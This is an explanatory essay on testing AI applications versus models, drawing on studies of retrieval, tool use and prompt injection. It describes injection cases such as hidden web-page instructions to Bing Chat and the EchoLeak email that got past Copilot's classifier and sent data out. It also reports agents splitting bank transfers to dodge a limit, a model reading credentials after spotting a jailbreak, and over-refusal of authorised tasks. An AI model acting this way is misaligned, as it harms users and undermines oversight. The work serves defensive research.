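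A test of GPT-4 alone might also have missed the Sydney episode because whether an output is a failure can depend on the product's purpose. A romance novelist may want a model to write a declaration of love, but a search engine should not make one to a journalist. Testers who got the same words from GPT-4 through an API might have had no reason to record them as a fault.

A specification can be too lax, however. Wang, Knight and colleagues observe that a company may profit from a chatbot that is fun, engaging and addictive, even if it is unhealthy for some vulnerable users. If the company's rules permit this, a red team that tests only against those rules will find nothing wrong. They therefore want red teams to also look for harms beyond the specification and tell the developer about gaps in it. They also consider having researchers judge every model by one outside standard instead. That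 would expose a company with weak rules, but the researchers would have to decide what is harmful in cases where people disagree.

Their paper states a position and reports no experiment showing that testing against specifications finds more serious problems. It also notes that a jailbreak that works by a general principle may succeed against many products at once, which favours some testing of the model. Separate tests of fifty products, each against its own rules, could find that same weakness fifty times.

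### Risk as a combination of model, application and authority

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, turn the argument from context into a definition that a deployer can work with. They assign risk to a combination of model, application and authority, where authority means the power to act that people have delegated to the system. They write a deployment scenario as

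*S* = (*M*, *C*, *D*, *T*, *A*, *H*)

Here *M* is the model or group of models, *C* is the process that assembles its prompt and context, *D* is the data it can reach, *T* is its tools and connections to other software, *A* is its authority, and *H* is human oversight and incident response. Two products with the same *M* can have very different risks.

When Bing Chat launched, *M* was an early version of GPT-4. *C* combined the metaprompt, the conversation and the search results, *D* was the web, and *T* was the search engine. *A* was small because Bing Chat could not send a user's emails or spend their money.

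Natanzi and Tang then propose a risk score, *R* = *f*(*E*, *F*, *I*, *D*, *O*). The five factors are:

- exposure (*E*), or how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system
- feasibility (*F*), which covers the knowledge, access and money an attacker needs
- impact (*I*)
- the maturity of the defences (*D*, which stood for data in the earlier formula)
- observability (*O*), or how well the organisation could reconstruct an incident afterwards.

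The function *f* is unspecified, so the score works as a checklist, and two assessors with the same facts could reach different rankings.

The survey gives medium priority to a public chatbot without tools, and high priority to an assistant that searches a company's private documents and to an agent that handles email, calendars and web pages. It rates risks as most urgent when a system combines untrusted content, private data and the ability to act. According to the survey, a system's tools and authority often predict risk better than the size of its model. These judgements are reasonable, but the survey does not test them against recorded incidents.

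The definition is most useful as a warning against judging risk by attack success rates alone. Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak of an isolated chatbot may be less dangerous than a prompt injection that works less often but targets an assistant with access to private documents and email. Suppose the jailbreak succeeds 60% of the time and produces offensive text that only the attacker reads, while the injection succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who sends 500 emails containing hidden instructions can expect about five to work, and each might leak a confidential file. A company that fixed problems in order of success rate would still fix the jailbreak first.

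The six-part definition also shows a problem with the argument from context. Almost every deployment differs from every other in at least one part, and many change from week to week. Taken literally, the argument would require a new red-team exercise for each customer and each update, which would be too expensive. Testers have to decide which differences matter, so they need evidence of how much a new data source or tool changes the model's behavior.

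### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument from context supports only half of Microsoft's conclusion. If harm depends on the application, testing the model alone is not enough, but it does not follow that anyone needs to test the model separately. A company could accept the argument and test only its finished products, reasoning that its users never encounter the model anywhere else. Separate tests of the model become less useful as harm depends more on the application.

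Engineering practice suggests a reason to red-team both models and applications. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objects to treating AI as a whole system when it is only one component. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) quotes his advice: "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." Engineers who build a safe system from unreliable components usually test the components too, because they need to know how each one fails before deciding what to put around it. This is a sensible reason to test a model, but it comes from the needs of design, not from the premises about context.

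Microsoft also gave separate reasons for testing the model. The first, in the Frontier Model Forum case study, was what the team had learned about GPT-4's failures. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* adds that testing the model shows early on how people could misuse it, establishes its capabilities and limits, and can help improve later versions. All of these reasons could hold even if every application had the same users, tools and filters. Their strength depends on whether testing the application would have supplied the same information in time.

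If testers could imitate an application well enough by giving the bare model its system prompt, typical documents and simulated users, separately red-teaming the finished product would add little beyond a check of the filters. The API comparison by Wang, Baumann and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a system prompt is enough. How well testers can imitate an application probably depends on what it contains, since fixed instructions are much easier to copy into a test than web pages that strangers can rewrite at any time.

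## What changes when a model is given documents to read?

Bing Chat and many later products use retrieval: software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on them. This reduces invented facts and lets a product use recent or private information without anyone retraining the model. A company that pairs a well-behaved model with a trustworthy collection of documents might expect safe answers. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested that expectation on eleven models and found it wrong for most of them. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for the method.)

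### Eleven models and five paragraphs of Wikipedia

An and colleagues collected 5,592 questions that they thought a model should not answer, in 16 risk categories based on OpenAI's policy. Each model first answered from its own knowledge, then answered again when given five paragraphs of English Wikipedia and told to use only those. A standard search program picked the paragraphs from about 20 million by matching their words to those of the question. In a third setting, the model could combine the paragraphs with its own knowledge, but this made almost no difference, so the figures below come from the second setting. Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. The researchers did not disguise the questions or alter the Wikipedia text.

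Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions when it had no documents and 9.2% when it did. Its failures also spread from 7 of the 16 categories to all 16, including misinformation and adult content. Eight of the eleven models, including GPT-4o, changed markedly.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety changed little when it was given documents, and it was the safest model with them. Zephyr, which lacked safety training, was about equally unsafe with or without documents. Gemma-7B looked safe with documents largely because it was bad at using them. When An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers, Gemma refused 22% of the questions, while no other model refused more than 5%.

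The researchers also checked the Wikipedia paragraphs. They counted a set of five as unsafe if Llama Guard 2 and a second model both flagged at least one paragraph, which happened for 5.3% of the sets. For eight of the models, the shares of unsafe answers were:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
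| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents made an unsafe answer much more likely, but they were too rare to explain most of the rise. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate breaks down as

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

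A company that removed every unsafe paragraph would therefore cut the rate only from 9.2% to 7.9%. The true benefit could be somewhat larger, because a paragraph counted as unsafe only if both judges flagged it.

### Why harmless documents might lead to harmful answers

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers the model gave when it was provided with safe documents, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. It turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit, and an explanation of how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting that denial. In other cases, the model added harmful material from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

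The researchers suspect a gap in safety training. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions that arrive on their own, and a request to combine information from several sources looks different, so the trained refusal may not take effect. The experiment did not test this directly. It changed the instruction along with the documents, so part of the rise might come from telling the model to answer from sources, whatever they contain.

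Two later studies help to separate these possibilities because they included irrelevant documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random documents. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the documents contained the answer and the fewest when the documents were random. A long input full of documents is therefore not enough to make a model unsafe. Some of this safety was superficial, however, since the models often declined only because the random documents lacked the information.

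Documents on the same topic clearly raised the harm rate in only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. In one case, a model refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent, but when given related documents, it noted that they did not contain the answer and then supplied one anyway. Three of the other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, stayed near or below their rate without documents. These results support An and colleagues less strongly than their own results for Llama-3-8B would suggest. This may be because many of An and colleagues' "safe" paragraphs contained part of an answer, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser deliberately left out the article containing the answer.

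An and colleagues also test how far their results depend on the judge. They used three automated judges and counted an answer as harmful if at least two agreed. On answers about fraud and scams, one judge flagged 0.2% and another 16.2%. All three judges' results followed broadly the same pattern across the four conditions, so the finding that retrieval raises harm is more reliable than the exact percentages.

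### Pages from the open web

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, used real web pages instead of Wikipedia. They gave eight open models 320 harmful requests and had GPT-4o score the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 when the model fetched a page on the request's topic, and 1.72 when it fetched an irrelevant one.

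Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. One model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after reading a page of emergency advice for fire wardens. The harmful details in such replies were often absent from the page, and models refused again when the researchers masked words specific to the topic. This fits the idea that a relevant page prompts the model to use information it learned in training.

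Nawal and colleagues also pasted the same pages directly into the prompt, which gave an average of 2.47. A tester who imitated the application like this would have seen nearly four-fifths of the rise without building a tool that could browse the web. This result is more encouraging for tests of the model than the API comparison by Wang, Baumann and colleagues, in which adding copies of the system prompts closed almost none of the gap.

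The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. Pages that argued against the request raised the score by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with an average of 0.45 for the open models. The scores of two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61. Safety training can evidently still work when documents are added, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results also suggest.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with open web search. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without retrieval, 85% with Wikipedia and 85% to 89% with web search. Adding safety instructions to the prompt had mixed results, though the researchers concluded that it does not solve the problem. On another set of requests, the instructions raised a small Llama model's refusals with web search from 61%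 to 82%, the same rate as without retrieval. On the first set, GPT-4o-mini's refusals with Wikipedia fell from 85% to 76% with the instructions, though that drop may be due to chance.

A developer can also change how the model is trained. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for good answers and safe search queries, and penalises unsafe queries. In models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, it cut harmful outputs by more than 90% compared with search agents trained only to be useful. Changing the model can therefore remedy a failure that appears only with retrieval, provided that somebody tests with retrieval and tells the developer.

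None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is still unknown. An and colleagues also applied one definition of harm to every use. For example, they counted unauthorised legal advice as unsafe, but acknowledged that answering legal questions might be acceptable in a system built on a library of statutes.

### What a test without documents still predicts

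Testing models without documents predicted fairly well which ones would fail most often with documents, but it predicted poorly how often they would fail. An and colleagues ranked the eleven models by safety in both settings. The rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order, and 0.90 without Gemma. Many of the questions that drew unsafe answers without documents also did so with them. The researchers concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it.

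The ranking is less useful for choosing between good models. A company could rule out Zephyr and Mistral-V0.3 from the model test alone, but the other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, all failed on 0.3% of questions in that test. With safe documents, the two Llama models failed about eleven times as often as Claude. The ranking also changed in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, where Qwen was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

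Jailbreaks transferred less well than ordinary failures. An and colleagues tried two automated methods that add text to a harmful question and adjust that text until the model complies. They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-V0.3, each on 50 questions it had refused both with and without documents, and ran each method five times per question. The attacks often worked on Llama-3-8B without retrieval, but most of the same prompts failed once the application added documents. The gap was smaller for Mistral.

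The researchers then tuned the attacks with the documents already in place, which worked better. But the text added by the attack also became part of the search query, so the application fetched different documents from the ones the attack had been tuned on. The experiment was small and assumed an attacker with full access to the model. Still, a red team that tests only the model could report jailbreaks that fail in the product and miss plain questions that succeed.

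### When a document contains instructions

In all of these experiments, the harmful request came from the user. Retrieval also allows prompt injection, in which planted text can make the model act against a user who has asked for nothing harmful. It works because the model does not reliably distinguish instructions from the other text it reads. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) called it *indirect* prompt injection when the text comes from a retrieved source instead of the user, and demonstrated it against Bing Chat in *Not what you've signed up for*.

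Researchers used a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser that let Bing Chat read the page a user had open. They hid instructions that a visitor could not see in pages stored on their own computers. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing answered, then began asking about the user's plans and work. When the user mentioned being a journalist, Bing asked whether they wrote under their real name, and later offered a link that would have passed the name to the attacker. The hidden text set the goal but did not specify the topics or persuasion techniques.

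Other pages made Bing give false summaries or tell users that they had won a gift card and needed to verify their account. An ordinary question was enough to produce these replies, whereas in the Sydney conversations users had drawn out the strange replies with their own prompts.

The demonstration also exposed a gap in Bing's safeguards. Bing ended the chat when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not block similar text in a web page. Testing GPT-4 alone could not have found this gap, because the safeguard was part of Bing. Testers who attacked the whole application only through the chat box would also have missed it, and might have concluded that the safeguard worked.

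The model's tendency to follow planted instructions is easier to find in advance. Before Bing Chat launched, Greshake and colleagues had built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with pretend search results, emails and an address book. In one, a planted email made the model send copies of the malicious instructions to the user's contacts. Microsoft could have looked for the basic weakness in the same way, with GPT-4 and an invented web page. Their paper gives examples instead of success rates, however, and its attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much less effective inside larger programs.

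### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails, chats and files, so a successful injection can do more damage there than in a search chatbot. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending a single email. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), the email contained instructions that could make Copilot put confidential information in a web address if it retrieved the email while answering the employee's question. The software then contacted that address automatically, as it would to load a picture, sending the information out without the employee clicking on anything.

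The email evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection and got round a safeguard that removed suspicious links. The page could contact only approved web domains, so the attack used an approved Microsoft domain to carry the data. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. Reddy and Gujral found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

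Willison (2025) attributed EchoLeak to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The application, Copilot, supplies all three. A tester with only the model could paste in a malicious email and see whether the model followed the instructions in it. A model that never followed them would have stopped the attack. But if the model sometimes did, the tester could not tell whether Copilot would retrieve a stranger's email alongside confidential files, or whether the software would contact an address the model had written. To find out, the tester would need a working Copilot account and an outside email address.

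After EchoLeak was fixed, Cato AI Labs found three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email that the victim need not open. It disclosed them on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Microsoft had released the fixes in September and November, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). Cato knows of no affected customers, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), but its researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since the same team exposed a similar flaw. Attackers have also begun to try the general method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes emails found by the security company Barracuda that target both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

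## What changes when a model is given tools?

Most harmful answers from a chatbot cause harm only if a person acts on them, but a model with tools can send emails or move money itself. To connect a tool, a developer describes its name, purpose and required details in the model's input, usually in a structured format. If the model's reply contains a correctly formed tool call, such as a request to transfer $500 to an account, the application carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model may then call another tool or write an answer for the user.

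When a model has tools, a refusal has to stop it from writing the tool call, as well as produce an apology. Much safety training uses examples of the model declining in words. Several research groups have tested whether that training also keeps a model from acting.

### GPT-OSS-20B in a sales assistant

In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both alone and inside an application. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each request over four rounds, using GPT-OSS-20B's replies to improve it. GPT-4o-mini also scored the results for harmfulness, and only the highest score counted as a success. The attacks on the model alone succeeded for 15 of the 38 requests (39%).

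The application was an assistant that analyses sales for a Shopify shop. It had six agents: one that talked to the user, a manager that wrote the final report, and four specialists in areas such as revenue and orders. Between them, they could run Python code and search the web and a document store. The researchers gave the assistant four ordinary queries and recorded the input to each of the 29 model calls it made. They then used each recorded input as the context for an attack.

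The 15 successful prompts were first added to the end of each context. They worked 57% of the time on average when they appeared as user messages, and 40% as tool output. Success rates ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the context.

The 57% success rate is weak evidence that the application offered any protection. The researchers had picked the 15 prompts because each had worked once on the model alone, and they did not report how often the same prompts worked on it a second time. Some would probably have failed by chance. Many of the positions were also artificial, because a customer can type to the main agent but cannot normally insert a user message into a specialist's input. The attack through tool output is more realistic, because text planted on a web page could reach the model that way.

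### Goals that failed against the model alone

Wicaksono and colleagues next ran new attacks in all 29 contexts for 15 of the 23 goals that had failed against the model by itself, this time letting the attacking model see the context. The success rate averaged 46% in contexts that ended in a tool call and 37% in the others. The researchers concluded that the agent had "agentic-only" vulnerabilities that the model by itself does not have.

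Extra attempts may explain part of this result. Each goal got four refinements against the model alone, but five in each of 29 agent contexts, or up to 145 in total. With a 1% chance of success per refinement, a goal would succeed 4% of the time in four refinements and 77% of the time in 145. Some goals would therefore have succeeded in at least one agent context even if the agent made no difference.

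The average for a single context is harder to dismiss, because it involves only one extra refinement. It still needs a baseline. Suppose that all 38 goals were equally hard and that every refinement had the same independent chance of success. A rate of 39% over four refinements then implies a chance of about 11.8% for each one. If the researchers had attacked the failed goals again with five refinements, still using the model alone, the expected success rate would have been

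1 − (1 − 0.118)⁵ ≈ 47%

If a second attempt on the model alone would have succeeded 47% of the time, the rates in the agent, 37% and 46%, are no higher. But the goals that failed the first time were probably harder than average, so a second attempt would probably have succeeded less often than that. Wicaksono and colleagues did not run that test, so their experiment cannot show how much the agent added.

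The attacks were also unstable. Successful prompts lost 50% to 80% of their effectiveness when the researchers repeated them in the same contexts. In one context, the success rate fell from 67% to 20% on a single retry. If success depends this much on chance, an attack goal that fails in four refinements can easily succeed later under the same conditions. A red team that finds such an attack should repeat it many times before and after a fix, because one failed retry is weak evidence that the fix worked.

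The comparison between contexts with and without tool calls is sounder, because both kinds had the same number of refinements. But all 29 contexts came from one application, and the researchers ran the model at its low reasoning setting, which they acknowledged might weaken its defences. The judge also scored harmful text rather than harmful actions, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether the agent would have misused its tools.

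### The same request in chat and with tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger payments to get around the limit. In one example, the user asked for a $2,000 transfer and called it an internal correction. Without tools, the model replied that the amount was over the limit, but with a transfer tool it made two $1,000 transfers.

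Yu and colleagues reported that violations rose from 0% without tools to as much as 85% with them. The 0% was guaranteed, because a model without a transfer tool cannot transfer money. A fairer baseline is how often the model proposed breaking the rules in writing. Llama never did, but with tools it broke or tried to break them in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. The effect of tools was less clear for Mistral, which gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of its text-only replies, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. When the request described an emergency, Mistral's violation rate was 18% both in text and with tools.

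*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models from different families on matched requests for chat and for tool use in finance, healthcare, education and law. It counted only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, to separate the effect of tools from a general weakness in refusing. Between 10% and 52% of those requests led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

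Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, 52%, though it refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat. Command R 7B refused a similar share in chat, 67%, but had the lowest rate, 10%. This was partly because it made tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe.

The matched requests differed in wording as well as in the presence of tools. The chat versions did not mention tools, while the others asked for particular ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the two effects. Yu and colleagues kept the wording the same, but did not test what happens when a model can see a tool but is told to reply in words.

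*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) added that condition. It used harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and changed the setting in steps while keeping the task the same. The table gives refusal rates on the harmful tasks for five of the eight open models tested.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
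|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Telling the models they were agents had little effect on refusals, but showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight. In this condition, the system prompt still encouraged tool use, which conflicted with the instruction to answer in prose. When the researchers removed that encouragement, refusals fell less, but still fell in every model.

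These results include GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Wicaksono and colleagues attacked. Without any jailbreak, it refused almost everything in chat but only about four-fifths of the same tasks when told to use tools. This is better evidence than the sales-assistant experiment that tools weaken the model's refusals. However, Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to identify refusals in chat but checked for particular function calls when tools were present, so the different measures may explain part of the gap.

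Chat tests were a poor guide to which models would carry out harmful tasks when given tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused nearly the same share of tasks in chat, but with tools one refused about 10% and the other 78%. Adding retrieval changed the models' ranking much less. A company choosing between these two models by their chat refusals could easily pick the one far more likely to carry out a harmful task.

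### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can also decline a request in writing after it has already made the harmful tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens in *Mind the GAP*, a different paper from the one by Wicaksono and colleagues. In February 2026, they tested six models that were then among the most capable, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models simulated tools in settings such as a pharmaceutical company and a law firm, and checked each run for both a forbidden call and a written refusal.

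All six models sometimes refused a request in writing and made a forbidden tool call in the same run. This happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs (roughly 5%) even when the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them. A monitoring system that looked only for refusals in the text would have misclassified those 211 runs as safe.

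Cartagena and Teixeira looked for a refusal only in the final answer, after the tool calls had finished, which complicates the result. In some runs, the model may have fetched private data and then declined to pass it on, which is less serious than leaking it. They argue that the call is itself the violation. This argument is convincing for a payment or a deletion, which a later refusal cannot undo, but less so for a search that exposes nothing to the user.

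Their experiment had no plain-chat condition, so it cannot show that a model would have refused the same request without tools. Gupta and colleagues incorrectly describe it as posing each request once in chat and once with tools. The two papers measure different failures, so their percentages are not comparable.

The application's instructions strongly affected how often the models avoided forbidden calls. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 73% of runs with the safety instructions, 31% with neutral ones and 16% with those that encouraged tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied less, from 95% to 74%. A developer who tests GPT-5.2 with tools but without the product's own system prompt could get a misleading result.

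Some of Claude's advantage came from using tools less. With neutral instructions, it made no calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak in its written reasoning and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle" whether the user had permission. The test software blocked those calls, but an application without such controls would have exposed the credentials, so testers need to know whether the application has them.

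*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found the same split between words and actions in smaller models browsing the web. The study gave seven open models harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that could fetch the page. In 33.6% of the replies that called the tool, the model also wrote a refusal. Fetching a page changes nothing on the website, so these calls did less direct harm than a bad payment would.

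Nawal and colleagues also showed why testers should check all of a model's replies, not only those that follow a tool call. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests, the lowest share of the seven models. But it often answered from its own knowledge instead, and 67% of all its replies were harmful. Counting only the harmful replies that followed a tool call would have ranked it the safest of the seven, when it was the third worst.

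### Why a refusal might not carry over

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes. Safety training mostly rewards good written answers, so it may affect the process that produces text more than the one that selects actions. They call this the dual pathway hypothesis and present it as a possible explanation, since they observed only the models' behaviour.

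Other researchers have looked for evidence inside open models. A model represents the text of a request as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with refusal, and researchers can score any new request by how far it lies along that direction.

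Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, used such scores to find out which part of an agent's input weakens refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of their harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. They measured how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores would give 0.5. Llama's AUROC fell from 0.927 in chat to 0.740 with the full agent input, and most of the fall came when the researchers added the tool descriptions. Adding an equally long but harmless passage to the chat prompt had much less effect.

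The format of the tool descriptions seemed to matter more than their meaning. The AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.885 when Pan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions as ordinary text, but only to 0.776 when they kept the structured format and replaced the meaningful words with invented ones. They suggest that training in tool use teaches models to associate this format with taking action, and that this association competes with refusal.

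They used the finding to design a safeguard. The model first judges whether a request is safe, with the tools described in ordinary text, and can use the tools only if the request passes. Across four models, the average refusal rate on harmful agent tasks rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same check with structured descriptions raised it to only 45.0%. However, GPT-5.4-mini, one of the two commercial models tested, refused 66.4% of harmful tasks with structured descriptions and 57.4% with ordinary text, though it handled fewer tasks correctly overall with the structured version. The format may explain the loss of refusals better in some models than in others.

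Rodríguez and colleagues interpret similar evidence differently from Pan and colleagues. They found that a direction learned from chat still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well when tools were present, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that the model still represents the harm but needs a stronger signal before it refuses. In chat, models refused even requests with low harm scores, while with tools they mostly refused only those with high scores. Pan and colleagues, who measured 0.74 for the same model, emphasise how much the signal has weakened. The measurements are closer than the two interpretations suggest, and tools may both weaken the signal and raise the threshold for refusal.

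Gupta and colleagues took requests that had led to unsafe calls and reset the model's refusal score to its level in chat, to test whether the model would then refuse. This prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma-3-27B, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call. When a model still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The refusal signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts, and in most of these models it explains only part of the failure.

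Nawal and colleagues found that training on text can carry over to tool use to some extent. They trained their seven models further on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, none of which included a tool call. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for roughly 95% or more of harmless requests. The results for the other four were unclear because the training also disrupted their normal use of the tool. They trained each model only once, so these figures are rough, but they still count against the strongest version of the claim, that refusals learned in text have no effect on actions.

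A developer could presumably improve on this by including tool calls in safety training, but none of these experiments shows how far the leading companies have already done so. Rodríguez and colleagues also could not tell which stage of training produced the gap.

### Recent models inside agent software

Many of the models in these experiments are small or old. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. These are not the leading models of December 2026, but they are the closest that any of the eight studies tested.

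Yang and colleagues wrote several versions of each task, all with the same tools. One version looked dangerous but the user had permission for it, while another looked routine but required an unauthorised action. For instance, deleting customer accounts might be an approved clean-up in one version and, in another, a request that sounds ordinary until the agent reads the account records. This design can reveal an agent that stays safe only by refusing anything that looks risky.

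The researchers ran GPT-5.5 with only the test's tools, then inside two agent programs, OpenClaw and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without its own agent software.

| System | Blocked unauthorised actions that looked routine | Completed authorised tasks that looked risky |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 98.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 99.5% | 36.6% |
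| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.6% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in its agent software | 94.3% | 45.6% |

GPT-5.5 blocked nearly all the unauthorised actions in every setting, and its larger problem was refusing legitimate work. OpenClaw, which encourages the model to keep using tools until it finishes, reduced those refusals somewhat without making the model noticeably less safe. DeepSeek's software made DeepSeek's own model more cautious on both unauthorised and legitimate tasks.

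These figures look far better than the 31% for GPT-5.2 in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, but the two studies used different methods, so the gap does not show that models improved that much in a few months. Cartagena and Teixeira used jailbreaks in most of their scenarios and, in several settings, counted any call to a tool that held sensitive data as forbidden, while Yang and colleagues had a model judge the whole run. Yang and colleagues' results also do not contradict the finding that tools weaken refusals, because they tested every system with tools and none in plain chat.

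The difference between adding tools and adding a finished product matters to a company deciding what to test. Most of these experiments used simulated tools, which a tester can connect to a base model through an API without building the application. This kind of test would have revealed the large drops in refusal that a chat-only test misses. For GPT-5.5, it would also have given nearly the same safety result as a test inside Codex or OpenClaw. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it would have shown 16% of unauthorised actions getting through, compared with about 6% in the model's own agent software.

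## What have later product failures shown?

When a released product fails, it has a fault that the company's tests missed. Outsiders usually learn the details from the company, which has to consider customers, regulators and sometimes a court case when deciding what to say.

### Grok's old instructions

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. It replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network, and people can also chat with it privately. On 8 July 2025, its public replies praised Adolf Hitler and called Grok "MechaHitler".

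xAI apologized for Grok's antisemitic posts and blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it called "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally restored some discarded instructions on how to interpret users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said Grok then drew on other people's posts even when they contained extremist views, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The code ran for 16 hours. xAI froze Grok's account on X but left private chat available, which fits its claim that the fault was in the public bot.

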